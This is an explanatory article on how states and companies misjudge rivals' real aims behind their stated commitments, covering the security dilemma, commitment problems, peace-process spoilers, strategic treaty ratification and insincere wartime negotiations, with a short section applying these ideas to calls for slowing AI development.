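# Misjudging a rival's real objectives when assessing its stated commitments

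## What does it mean to misjudge a rival's objective?

A government or company misjudges a rival's objective when it is wrong about the outcome the rival ultimately prefers. The mistake does the most damage when the rival has made a promise, because the right response depends on what the rival wants. Political scientists have studied the problem mainly in connection with war and arms races, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work. Governments that treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a strategic asset face the same problem, as do companies competing to build the most advanced AI systems.

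Chinese leaders have repeatedly said that China has "no intention to replace the United States". In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) examined that phrase and two others, drawing on 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, China's leader. They concluded that China is a status quo power with limited aims concerning its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade. Officials in Washington have heard the same assurances and drawn the opposite conclusion. Kang and colleagues illustrate the view they reject by quoting Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, who said in 2022 that China alone had both the intent to reshape the international order and, increasingly, the power to do it.

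In *Correspondence*, a letter to the journal that published the study, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) objected that such data show only what China says it wants. Kang and colleagues had granted that the stated goals might be empty rhetoric, but argued that they at least show what China wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones answered that what China wants its people to believe can also differ from what its leaders believe. Mastro (2018), a political scientist, had argued that Chinese leaders are telling the truth when they say they do not want to take Washington's place at the top. Even if they are, a state can decline to lead the world and still badly want to control its own neighborhood.

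### Objectives, intentions and promises

An actor's objective is the outcome it ultimately prefers. Its strategy is its general approach to achieving that outcome, and its capability is what it is able to do. An intention is a plan to act in a particular way. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato uses the word in this sense in his Belfer Center policy brief *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), for a state's plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. A stated commitment is a public or formal promise about one's own future conduct.

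Two states can make the same commitment with different objectives. Suppose that each promises to keep warships out of a disputed strait for five years. One depends on trade and wants the strait to stay peaceful, while the other wants to control the strait and needs five years to build a fleet. Both will behave the same way for those five years. Game theorists call an actor's hidden preferences its type, and an observer who watches only the strait cannot tell the two types apart until the sixth year.

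Actors with the same objective can also form opposite intentions. Rosato points out that a state that wants only security may plan to get it peacefully or by eliminating its rivals. According to one of the letters in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), even if Beijing's goals have never changed, its tempo of operations and tolerance for risk have risen as its power has grown. A rival may therefore behave more boldly than it did ten years ago and still have the same objective.

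### Three errors and their costs

An observer can trust a false commitment. If the neighbors of the strait believe the state that is secretly building a fleet, they lose five years in which they could have prepared to face it. This error leaves the victim open to exploitation, and the harm depends on the victim's position. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor's aims were plain and then stop it, but Austria, with strong powers on its borders, would already have been in grave danger by the time it was sure.

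An observer can also distrust a sincere commitment. Suppose the trading state meant what it said, but its neighbors build warships against it anyway. The trading state sees the warships and builds its own. Both sides pay for ships they did not want, and the strait becomes more dangerous.

Guarding against one of these errors makes the other more likely, but a rough calculation shows when trust is the better policy. Let *L* be the loss from trusting a dishonest rival, *C* the loss from rebuffing an honest one, and *p* the probability that the rival is honest. Trust has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*L* < *pC*, or *p* > *L*/(*L* + *C*). If the two losses are equal, trust is better whenever the rival is more likely than not to be honest. If betrayal would do nine times as much damage as a needless quarrel, the observer has to be more than 90 percent sure. By this reasoning, Austria needed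 much better evidence than Britain did to justify relying on the same promise.

The remaining error is to mistake the kind of aim a rival has. An observer may judge correctly whether a promise is honest and still be wrong about what the rival is after, and so pick the wrong counter-move. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) distinguishes expansionist states, which are determined to extend their power, from opportunistic ones, which would like a change in their favor but hold back when the likely losses look high. A firm defense may be enough to stop an opportunist but may only postpone a fight with a determined expansionist. A rival with a blocking objective, which chiefly wants to keep others from getting something, will not settle for a share of it. Kang and colleagues argue that American policy makes this kind of error by preparing for war against a country whose main aims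 lie elsewhere, and so neglecting the economic and diplomatic contest, where military preparation is little use.

### How far apart, and how much it matters

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, divides a rival's goal into content and intensity. Content is the distance between the two sides' ideal outcomes on an issue. Intensity is how much a side values each additional bit of the thing in dispute, which writers on bargaining often call resolve. How compatible two actors are depends on both.

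Suppose a state controls a fishing ground and wants to keep all of it. Three neighbors might claim part of it. The modest neighbor wants 10 percent and values each percentage point at 5 units, so its claim is worth 50 units. The lukewarm neighbor wants 80 percent but values each point at only half a unit, so its claim is worth 40. The ambitious neighbor wants 80 percent and values each point at 5 units, so its claim is worth 400. If fighting would do 100 units of damage to any of them, the modest and lukewarm neighbors would not fight even if they were certain to win, but the ambitious neighbor would fight if its chance of winning were better than one in four.

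An observer who considered only content would confuse the lukewarm neighbor with the ambitious one and arm against both. Considering only intensity would lead the observer to confuse the modest neighbor with the ambitious one instead. Most public promises concern content ("we seek no more than this") and give little idea of how much the speaker cares.

An actor that wants to avoid opposition has reason to play down the differences between its goals and the other side's. Yoder calls this reassurance. An actor that is bargaining has reason to exaggerate, and may claim to want more than it does in the hope of getting the part it values. A rival can do both at once. Yoder's example is the United States and China, which bargain over Taiwan while the United States remains unsure whether China will uphold or challenge the existing rules of the world economy.

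### Sincere promises that fail

A broken promise is weak evidence that whoever made it was lying. Jervis wrote that leaders who are fully committed to the present order "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". They may change their minds or lose office, and new dangers or opportunities may make the old policy look foolish to people who adopted it in good faith.

A shift in power can lead a state to break a promise even when neither side's objectives change. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows this with a model in which each state fully understands the other's motives. In an invented example, a rising state and a declining state dispute something worth 1 unit a year. Both value next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's, so holding the disputed thing forever is worth 10. War costs each side 1. The rising state would win a war this year with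 probability 0.3, and from next year onward with probability 0.7.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. The rising state can expect 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. A permanent split of 65 percent to the declining state and 35 percent to the rising one would be worth 6.5 and 3.5, so both would prefer it to war. The rising state can sincerely offer this split. A year later, however, it can expect 6 from a war, and it can press for 80 percent, the most that the declining state would give up without a fight. The declining state expects this. Even if it received everything this year, peace would give it a total of only 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, so it attacks.

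In Fearon's notation, the attack is rational whenever *δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)², where *δ* is the discount factor, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of victory before and after the shift, and *c* is the declining state's cost of war. With the numbers above, the left side is 0.33, far greater than the right side's 0.01. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not fear a future invasion.

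Insincerity and the inability to bind oneself are therefore separate problems, though they can look alike from outside. Both were present in the crisis of July 1914. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, was insincere when he pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference to mediate the dispute. Russia's problem was that it could not bind itself. Its leaders might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to head off a preventive attack by Germany and Austria, but Fearon judges such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing", because a stronger Russia would have been drawn to press its advantage whatever it had wanted beforehand.

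He suggests that something similar may have contributed to the Winter War of 1939. Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad, largely because the Finns believed he would use them to extract more concessions.

Better evidence about a rival's aims helps against insincerity, but not when the rival cannot bind itself to keep its word. In that case, the commitment needs an outside enforcer or a change in the situation that removes the temptation to break it. Fearon notes that a rising state may even gain by giving away part of its new strength, since doing so may prevent an attack.

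Both kinds of doubt appeared in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. JD Vance, the US vice president, doubted the motive. The companies' pleas for regulation struck him as "a bit of a Trojan horse", as TechRadar reported in *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that the concern might be genuine, and his objection didn't depend on Amodei's motive. Anthropic was winning a commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf objected to letting such an industry police itself.

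### The security dilemma

States take precautions because a peaceful rival may later become hostile, but many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. This problem is called the security dilemma. Jervis illustrates it with the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that the fleet could only be a weapon against Britain. Jervis agrees that the German navy was an anti-British instrument, but adds that the British often overlooked how their own navy looked from Germany. Yoder describes the purest version of the dilemma, in which states with compatible goals come into conflict because each wrongly distrusts the other. Fearon cautions that mutual fear does not by itself explain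 a war, because one still has to explain why the two sides could not have settled their dispute by talking.

### Can anyone know what a rival intends?

Some scholars think such talking rarely works, because no state can be confident about another's plans. John Mearsheimer, who holds that great powers have little choice but to compete for power, said in an interview, *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), that the future intentions of other states are "simply unknowable". Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behavior is a reliable guide to its intentions.

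Rosato's Belfer Center brief explains why a rival's intentions are hard to know. Only a few people know a state's plans, and they can lie about them. Even with the archives open, historians still disagree over whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or hegemony. A state's weapons reveal little about its intentions because it is hard to tell which are defensive, and delegates at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on this. What an observer learns about current plans may also be out of date after the next change of government. Rosato's later book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), examines cases that supposedly involved mutual trust, including Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906, and finds acute uncertainty in those too.

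Others believe that states can learn enough about a rival's objectives to act on. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) published replies to Rosato in *Correspondence*. *Against Optimism*, a chapter of Rosato's book, sets out and disputes the arguments for this view. One is that a state's declarations, interests and actions can occasionally be a reliable guide. Another is that several clues, each weak alone, may be reliable together.

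Mearsheimer's interviewers cited Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who cut the forces best suited to surprise attack and gradually persuaded the West that he was not hiding aggressive aims. Mearsheimer replied that the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the West was reacting to its lost capabilities and had learned little about its intentions. The interviewers also argued that always assuming the worst is self-defeating. Mearsheimer accepted that states sometimes miss chances for peace, but thought they had to compete anyway to survive. He also conceded that proof that states can communicate their intentions would deal his theory "a mortal blow".

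Part of the disagreement is about how much certainty a decision requires. Rosato asks whether a great power can be confident about a rival's intentions, and a cautious optimist can agree that it seldom can. Yoder, who thinks reassurance is difficult but possible, claims only that a well-chosen act lets observers separate honest rivals from dishonest ones "at least probabilistically". Raising the estimated chance that a rival is honest from 50 to 70 percent is useful mainly to a state that could survive being cheated, and Mearsheimer's theory assumes that great powers have to reason as if survival were at stake.

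## What aims can lie behind a stated goal?

Suppose two countries are competing for a technology that will give a decisive advantage to whichever gets it first. Each government says it is in the race only because the other is, and calls on the other to stop. An observer trying to work out what one of these governments wants might consider three types. The win type mainly wants to come first. The blocking type mainly wants to keep its rival from coming first and does not mind whether it ever gets the technology itself. The restraint type would like neither country to have it. The table gives illustrative values for each outcome to each type.

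| Type | Own lead | Mutual restraint | Rival's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Blocking | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Restraint | 3 | 10 | 0 |

Let *p* be a country's chance of coming first if both race. Without an agreement, each country expects the other to keep racing, so a country that stops alone gives its rival the lead and gets a payoff of 0. Racing gives the win type an expected payoff of 10*p*, the blocking type 6*p* and the restraint type 3*p*. These are all more than 0 if *p* is above 0, so all three types race.

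If the rival alone stops, the country is sure to lead. Compared with racing, it gains 10(1 − *p*), 6(1 − *p*) or 3(1 − *p*), depending on its type. With an even chance of coming first (*p* = 0.5), that is 5, 3 or 1.5. All three types therefore have a reason to call on the rival to stop, so an observer who hears the call and sees the country racing learns nothing about its type. This evidence is equally probable whether or not the country is sincere, which means its likelihood ratio is 1.

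The types differ in what they would do once both sides had stopped. The win type gets 4 from mutual restraint and could get 10 by secretly starting again. The restraint type would lose 7 by cheating in this way. The blocking type gets 6 either way, so even a small penalty for cheating would make it keep the deal. Yoder calls the win type's ranking "prisoners' dilemma" preferences and the restraint type's "stag hunt" preferences, after two standard games. An offer can separate the types by exploiting this difference, which racing and appeals to the rival don't reveal.

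The win type prefers mutual restraint to racing when its chance of coming first, *p*, is below 40 percent (4 > 10*p*). A country that badly wants to win but is behind may therefore want a truce and still intend to break it. The restraint type races only because it expects its rival to race. With an even chance of coming first, it would rather stop if it saw more than about an 18 percent chance that the rival would stop at the same time.

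### Blocking a rival

In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union aimed to block an American missile deployment. It had SS-20 nuclear missiles within range of Western Europe, and the United States was preparing to station its own Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Talks on these weapons opened in November 1981. ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), drawn from an archive of American diplomats' recollections, describes Moscow as set on blocking the Pershings without giving up its SS-20s. President Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. When the Pershings arrived in November 1983, the Soviet negotiators walked out.

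A government that wanted only to block its rival's missiles would have accepted zero on both sides. Moscow refused, so it evidently valued its own missiles too. The offer was also lopsided. Wittner points out in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that the Soviet Union would have removed 1,100 missiles in return for a promise not to deploy American ones that did not yet exist. The refusal therefore fits both a government that wanted to block the American missiles and one that wanted to keep a lead. Talks resumed in March 1985, and in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty that eliminated the missiles on both sides. By then the Pershings were in Europe, and Moscow had to give something up to get rid of them.

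Critics who believe that AI companies call for a slowdown to hold back their competitors are accusing them of the same kind of objective.

### Spoiling a settlement

Some parties want an agreement to fail. In *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, a study of civil wars, the political scientist Stephen Stedman (2000) defines spoilers as leaders and parties who believe an emerging peace threatens their power, world view and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. He sorts them by their goals. A limited spoiler has limited goals, such as a share of power or safety for its followers, but it may make heavy sacrifices for them and refuse to bargain over them. A total spoiler wants exclusive power and will not change that goal. A greedy spoiler's goals grow when the costs and risks look low and shrink when they look high.

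RENAMO, a rebel movement in Mozambique, was known as the "Khmer Rouge of Africa". It stalled on its commitments to peace and threatened to boycott elections and return to war. Stedman nevertheless classes it as a limited spoiler. The United Nations (UN) met some of its costly demands, and RENAMO entered parliament, accepted an election defeat and disarmed. This ended a war that had killed 800,000 people.

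In Angola, the rebel movement UNITA signed a peace agreement in 1991 but lost the election that followed, and its leader, Jonas Savimbi, went back to war in 1992. About 300,000 people died. International mediators relied on inducements, and even offered Savimbi a continued role in negotiations after he had returned to war. Stedman regards UNITA as greedy, and thinks inducements alone only encourage such a party to demand more.

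Stedman's total spoilers include the Khmer Rouge, which signed the Paris Peace Accords for Cambodia but then refused to demobilize its soldiers and boycotted the elections. They also include the CDR, a Hutu extremist party in Rwanda, which had no part in the 1993 Arusha peace agreement and committed genocide to prevent its implementation. A spoiler that has signed an agreement, as the Khmer Rouge did, has a reason to hide its aims, because it wants the peace to continue as long as the peace strengthens it. It has to comply enough to appear to support the peace, but not so much that it weakens its army. Stalling in talks serves the same purpose.

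Different motives can produce the same breach, so it is hard for an observer to infer the motive from the breach alone. A faction that signs an agreement and then refuses to disarm may want peace but fear what its enemy will do once it has no weapons. It may want peace on better terms. Or it may have signed only to gain power, and intend to fight if the agreement does not deliver it. A guarantee of safety would help if the faction is afraid to disarm, but not if it signed only to gain power.

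Rwanda's president, Juvenal Habyarimana, signed the Arusha agreement but delayed carrying it out. Analysts disagreed over whether he was an extremist waiting for a chance to return to war or a pragmatist constrained by extremists. The UN tried to make him comply by threatening to withdraw its peacekeepers. The threat put pressure on Habyarimana, but it also emboldened the extremist CDR, which stood to gain from the peacekeepers' departure.

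Later scholars have questioned whether a party's type is fixed. *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories*, published by E-International Relations, contrasts Stedman's approach, which focuses on a party's leadership and organization, with work that focuses on the circumstances in which a party sees a chance to wreck a peace. It argues that policy makers could usefully combine the two. Stedman's own scheme allows for some change, since a greedy spoiler's goals depend on the risks and a new leader can turn a total spoiler into a limited one. His classification rests on five cases. He judged each party by evidence of its intentions at the time, but it is easier to decide what counts as good evidence after the outcome is known.

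### Signing for reputation

Governments sometimes sign treaties that they do not expect to keep. *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2009) divides governments facing a human rights treaty into three groups. Sincere ratifiers value the treaty's content and expect to comply. False negatives support the principles but fail to ratify, often because of obstacles at home. In 2009 the United States, for example, had fairly good legal protections for women but had not ratified the main convention on discrimination against them. Strategic ratifiers sign for some immediate gain, such as praise or relief from criticism, and gamble that nobody will hold them to the text. Simmons thinks this is worthwhile mainly when a government cares little about the distant future and outsiders have little information about what it does.

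According to *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations*, on average 83 percent of the parties to the United Nations Convention Against Torture violated it at least minimally each year, and 42 percent did so systematically. These figures do not show how many signed in bad faith, because a government may sign sincerely and then fail to control its police.

The evidence that such signatures earn states a good reputation is also weaker than many scholars assumed. Nielsen and Simmons, in *Rewards for Ratification* (2015), looked for increases in foreign aid, trade and investment agreements, and public praise after states accepted four human rights commitments, two of them under the torture convention. They found almost no evidence of any reward. They could not observe leaders' expectations, so some leaders may have signed in the mistaken belief that rewards would follow.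 But governments watch one another, so later signatories should have noticed if the rewards never came.

A treaty can also bind a government that signed it insincerely. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the torture convention in 1988. Ten years later, British police detained Pinochet in London, and the convention was central to the legal case against him. Simmons quotes Pinochet's former human rights adviser as saying that such a use of the treaty "never occurred to us".

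The convention can also affect what citizens expect. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons, 2012) describes surveys from between 2005 and 2011 that asked well-informed people in the United States and Colombia whether their government should limit the psychological abuse of detainees, even if this hampered intelligence gathering somewhat. A random half of each sample also read that the convention outlawed such abuse and that their country had ratified it. The results suggested that people who know of a commitment hold their government to it. They show how a promise that began as a gesture could become harder to break, though a survey answer puts far less pressure on a government than a protest or a lost election.

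### Speaking to someone else

A government may make a promise to a rival, or to the world, that is really meant for an audience at home. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture*, built a model in which an authoritarian government signs the convention and then deliberately violates it to send a message to its domestic opponents. Signing exposes a leader who tortures to a greater risk of prosecution if he ever loses power. Only a leader determined to stay in office would take that risk and go on torturing, so the opposition learns that he will fight hard to keep power. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2012) present evidence that the worst offenders join the convention more often than milder regimes do. Simmons's strategic ratifier hopes to avoid any consequences of its commitment, whereas this model depends on the risk of prosecution to make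 the message believable. A foreign observer who asked only whether the government meant to stop torturing would correctly conclude that it did not, but would miss why it signed.

The audience may also be a third country. In a speech on November 18, 1981, Reagan proposed removing all the intermediate-range missiles, an offer that became known as the zero option. NATO had planned to base 572 American missiles in Western Europe, and antinuclear activists there were protesting against the plan. Wittner, a historian of the antinuclear movement, found that officials disagreed about whether the proposal was designed to fail but agreed that it was connected with antinuclear feeling. Reagan wrote that it "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". The offer was formally made to Moscow, but its success with Europeans did not depend on Moscow's answer.

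### Asking for more than one wants

Iklé and Leites (1961), in *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities*, illustrate exaggerated demands with a disarmament treaty in which Blue and Red disagree only about the number of inspections. Blue wants as many as possible and would rather have no treaty than accept fewer than 12 or 13. It estimates that the most Red would accept is between 18 and 21. If Blue asks for 23, it is taking what Iklé and Leites call a sham bargaining position, a demand it doesn't expect Red to accept. Coming down from 23 to 22 would be a sham concession, while coming down from 18 to 16 would be a genuine one.

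In a negotiation between two sides, Blue and Red, Blue may have several reasons to open by demanding more than it expects Red to accept. Red may accept more than Blue estimated. The high demand also conceals Blue's real minimum and gives Blue something to concede when custom requires each side to answer the other's concessions. But Red may conclude that no agreement is possible, or that Blue does not want one, and break off the talks.

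In September 1978, President Jimmy Carter brought together Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel at Camp David. On the second day, Sadat gave Carter a harsh proposal for a settlement and three pages of concessions he was willing to make, according to the editors' notes to the State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings*. Begin saw only the proposal. Carter had warned him that Sadat would bring a proposal "that you will not be able to accept", as Begin recounts in notes taken that evening by a member of the Israeli delegation, Rubinstein (1978). Begin still treated the proposal as an insurmountable obstacle, while Carter and his advisers, who had seen the concessions, knew that Sadat was ready to make changes at once.

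Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had told him in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that he could not expect the two leaders to reveal their fall-back positions in front of each other, but might be able to move them in private. Both leaders signed two framework agreements on September 17. Sadat's opening demand was a poor guide to what he would accept, and an observer who took it literally would have wrongly concluded that he did not want a settlement.

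High demands are not always exaggerated, however. *The Scope of Demands*, a chapter by the political scientist Robert Trager, explains when they can be informative. Suppose that a moderate demand has an 80 percent chance of success and an extreme one 30 percent, and that a refused demand gains nothing. A side that values the moderate outcome at 6 and the extreme one at 10 expects 4.8 from the moderate demand and 3 from the extreme one, so it makes the moderate demand. A side that values the moderate outcome at only 1 and the extreme one at 10 expects 0.8 and 3, so it makes the extreme demand. An observer can then infer from an extreme demand that the side making it places little value on the moderate outcome. If the extreme demand had a 70 percent chance of success, both sides would make it, and the observer could not tell them apart.

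Trager's example is the ultimatum to Iraq in February 1991. The United States insisted that Iraqi troops leave Kuwait City in two days and the rest of Kuwait in seven. Iraq had offered to leave the city in four days and the rest in 21. Its army could not have taken its equipment with it on the shorter timetable, so Iraq was much less likely to agree. The United States gave up its best chance of a withdrawal without a ground war by insisting on that timetable, so Iraqi leaders could infer that it was willing to fight to weaken their army.

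### Mixed motives and who benefits

An actor can have both a hidden aim and its stated one, unlike in the cases so far, where the hidden aim replaced the stated one. For example, a promise to limit a dangerous weapon may make everyone safer and also preserve the lead of the country that proposes it.

Officials in the Reagan administration had different aims for the zero option. Time reported that Reagan liked its boldness and the sweeping cuts it promised, while Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator, liked it as a starting point. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, was in no hurry to reach an agreement and did not see the likely Soviet refusal as a drawback, according to History News Network. His superior, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, at first had doubts because "he was afraid that the Soviets would accept it".

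Skeptics at the time called the zero option propaganda. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* disagrees, and the United States did sign a treaty on those lines in 1987. The treaty shows that Washington was willing to accept a deal by then, but not that Perle or Weinberger had wanted one in 1981. The people who made the offer had different objectives, so it is a mistake to judge the sincerity of "the United States" as if it had only one.

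Observers often try to settle such cases by asking who benefits, and infer that a rival is insincere if its promise would help it. This is usually weak evidence, because governments and companies seldom volunteer promises that hurt them, whatever their motives. Suppose that an observer thinks the rival is as likely to be sincere as not, and then learns that its promise would benefit it. If 90 percent of sincere promises and 95 percent of insincere ones benefit their makers, the estimated chance that the rival is sincere falls from 50 percent to about 49 under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

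Finding that a promise benefits its maker would be strong evidence of insincerity only if sincere promises were usually sacrifices. If just 10 percent of sincere promises benefited their makers, this finding would cut the estimated chance that a promise is sincere from 50 percent to below 10 percent. Finding that a promise hurts its maker is more useful. On the original figures, 10 percent of sincere promises and 5 percent of insincere ones hurt their makers, so the estimate rises from 50 to 67 percent.

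In the technology race, asking who benefits from a halt can even mislead, because the restraint type, which honestly wants a halt, can gain the most from it. For a country that is behind, with a 30 percent chance of coming first, a halt by both sides is worth 1 more than racing if the country is the win type, 4.2 more if it is the blocking type and 9.1 more if it is the restraint type.

The advantage a rival gains from a promise matters if the promise depends on it. Suppose a company supports a safety rule both because it fears accidents and because the rule burdens its competitors. If the fear is enough by itself, the company will keep supporting the rule after its competitors have caught up, but if it needs both reasons, its support will end when the advantage does. An observer who has found the advantage therefore still needs to ask what the rival would do without it.

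Self-interest can also make a promise more reliable. Simmons argues that most governments ratify human rights treaties because they support them and expect to comply without too much difficulty. A long-established democracy that signs the torture convention has little to change and may enjoy being seen to sign. It is likely to keep its word largely out of self-interest.

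## How do insincere negotiations work, and can the other side tell?

Negotiations are insincere when at least one side seeks something other than an agreement, such as time or reputation. Insincere talks suit a rival with a blocking objective, and also one that hopes for better terms later. In *How Nations Negotiate*, Fred Iklé called the results of talks that are unrelated to reaching an agreement "side-effects". *Words of War* (Min 2025) builds a theory of wartime diplomacy on this idea. By negotiating, a government can gain time, gather intelligence about its opponent, find an audience for its propaganda or escape pressure to make peace. The political scientist Oliver Richmond wrote in 1998 that disputants with "devious objectives" may accept a mediator to regroup or win recognition, with no plan to compromise.

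Hassan Rouhani, later Iran's president, described how his country had gained time in its nuclear talks with European governments. Iran was installing equipment at its Isfahan site during the talks, and Rouhani said that "by creating a calm environment, we were able to complete the work on Isfahan". Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv (2013), in *False Negotiations*, quote this as a possible sign of insincerity. The remark is not conclusive, because a negotiator has reason to tell his own side that he gave nothing away.

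Israel used diplomacy to shift blame during its first war with the Arab states. In the autumn of 1948 its UN delegation helped draft a Security Council resolution that told the armies to return to earlier lines and negotiate. Israel was gaining ground and stood to lose if the armies complied. But it expected the Arab states to reject the resolution, and when they did, they drew the criticism while Israel kept advancing in the Negev Desert. Iklé thought that governments seldom dare to refuse talks, because parliaments, allies and the public praise any government that is willing to negotiate and don't look closely at its motives. He compared governments that negotiate for show to the Pharisee at prayer, who cares above all about performing the ceremony properly.

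### What each side has if talks fail

The reversion outcome, which negotiation manuals call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is what a party can expect if talks end without a deal. Min gives the example of an artist who would sell a painting for $500 but turns down $750 because she expects another buyer to pay $1,000. If no other buyer appears, she will take $500 or even less. Her refusal of $750 is sincere, and it depends entirely on what she thinks will happen if she says no.

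An insincere negotiator expects an alternative to be better than anything now on offer, but must keep talking for that alternative to remain available. Glozman and colleagues give the example of a company bargaining with a government official who will soon leave office. The company expects easier terms from the official's successor, but if it walks out, the official may sign with a competitor. It therefore keeps talking and avoids agreeing.

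Many formal models of war assume that if talks fail, the fighting resumes where it left off. Min argues that talking can change what happens after talks fail, for better or worse. It makes things worse if the enemy takes an offer to talk as a sign of weakness and fights harder. Mastro and Siegel (2023) call this the adverse inference problem, and report that in more than half of the wars since the Second World War, at least one side refused to talk, publicly or privately, for the whole war.

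The Ottoman Empire faced this problem in December 1877, after Russia captured the fortress town of Plevna. The Ottoman government asked other powers to help arrange a peace, in a message worded to sound unhurried. Five days later it had to send another, insisting that it did not approach them "as a vanquished State". Russian troops reached Constantinople by the end of January, and the peace terms were harsh.

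Even without a deal, a side benefits from talking if a lull in the fighting lets its army bring up reserves, or if the other side gets the blame when the talks collapse.

### Outside pressure and news from the battlefield

Min's theory has two factors. The first is how easily outsiders can press the warring parties to talk, which depends on things like international organizations, professional mediators and norms against war. Outside pressure makes talks more common, whatever the parties want from them, because attending a meeting called by a third party doesn't look like begging for peace. The second factor is how much the fighting has revealed about who will win. If each army has won two of the first four battles, both governments can still believe that a pause would turn the war in their favor. If one army has won all four, the loser has less to gain from a pause and more reason to settle.

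An invented example shows how the two factors combine. Suppose fighting on is worth 25 to a government and the best deal it could get is worth 22. Stalling would add 15 to the value of fighting on, because it gives the government time to bring up reserves, but would subtract 20 because it makes the government look weak. Stalling is therefore worth 20, and the government does best to fight on without talks. If a mediator's invitation reduces the loss from looking weak to 5, stalling is worth 35 and becomes the best option. After a run of defeats, fighting on is worth only 10, a pause would add just 3, and the government has no appearance of strength left to lose. Stalling is then worth 13, so the government does best to accept a deal, even though the best one available is now worth only 16.

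| Situation | Refuse to talk | Stall | Settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided war, no mediator | 25 | 20 | 22 |
| Undecided war, mediator invites both sides | 25 | 35 | 22 |
| Run of defeats | 10 | 13 | 16 |

The government refuses to talk in the first situation, stalls in the second and settles in the third, though its underlying objective in the war could be the same throughout. Sincerity in Min's sense therefore describes a round of talks, not a government's character.

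The Russo-Polish War of 1919–20 illustrates the change. Delegates who met secretly in July 1919 failed to agree, but they exchanged concessions and arranged to meet again. Thirteen months later, during the battle for Warsaw, the two sides met in Minsk. Each made demands it expected the other to reject, because both wanted to see who would win. The talks collapsed within a week. Poland won the battle, and the two governments signed a peace protocol that October.

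### Two centuries of wars

Min tested the theory on 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He used more than 350 sources to determine, for each of 36,834 days of war, whether official representatives were exchanging proposals to end it. They did not do so on about 83 percent of those days. Min found 189 periods of negotiation, with a median length of nine days, and only 49 ended the war.

Nobody can read the intentions of so many governments, so Min instead recorded whether the belligerents had sought the talks themselves or outsiders had brought them about. Of the 113 periods of talks that belligerents had sought, 34 percent ended the war, compared with 14 percent of the 76 that outsiders had prompted. Talks that the belligerents sought could still involve a mediator. Theodore Roosevelt mediated between Russia and Japan in 1905, but Japan had quietly asked him to step in, so Min counts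 those talks as the belligerents' own.

Negotiation became much more common after 1945, when the UN and other institutions gave outsiders more ways to press for peace. Belligerents held talks on 11 percent of war days before then and 28 percent after. Outsiders prompted 23 percent of the earlier negotiations and 67 percent of the later ones. Min estimated that, compared with a day without talks, talks the belligerents sought raised the odds of a war ending the next day by a factor of 11.8, while talks outsiders prompted raised them by a factor of 2.8.

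Battlefield results affected negotiations broadly as the theory predicts, though some of the evidence is less clear. Min scored how one-sided the battles of the previous 60 days had been. Before 1945, each additional point made talks 15 percent more likely to begin and 27 percent more likely to end in a settlement. After 1945, the effect on whether talks began was too small to distinguish from zero. Each point made talks about 120 percent more likely to end in a settlement, a larger effect than before, but the estimate is imprecise and could be anywhere from 18 to 316 percent.

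These figures show that talks prompted by outsiders fail more often, but not that they are insincere. Min examined 151 attempts at mediation after 1945 and found that half came in the first third of the war, and that outsiders were no more likely to step in when the stakes were higher. This is evidence against the idea that these talks fail because mediators choose the most hopeless wars. But two governments that negotiate early, before either knows who is winning, may both want peace and still be too far apart to agree. In the data, their talks would look the same as stalling.

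The fighting that follows failed talks is better evidence that talks can serve the war effort. Min compared the 60 days before each of about 140 unsuccessful rounds with the 60 days after. The fighting tended to become more one-sided, usually in favor of the state that had been attacked, which would have had less time to prepare before the war. The shift was largest after the first failed round. He found no such shift when he repeated the test on randomly chosen periods, so the passage of time alone is unlikely to explain it.

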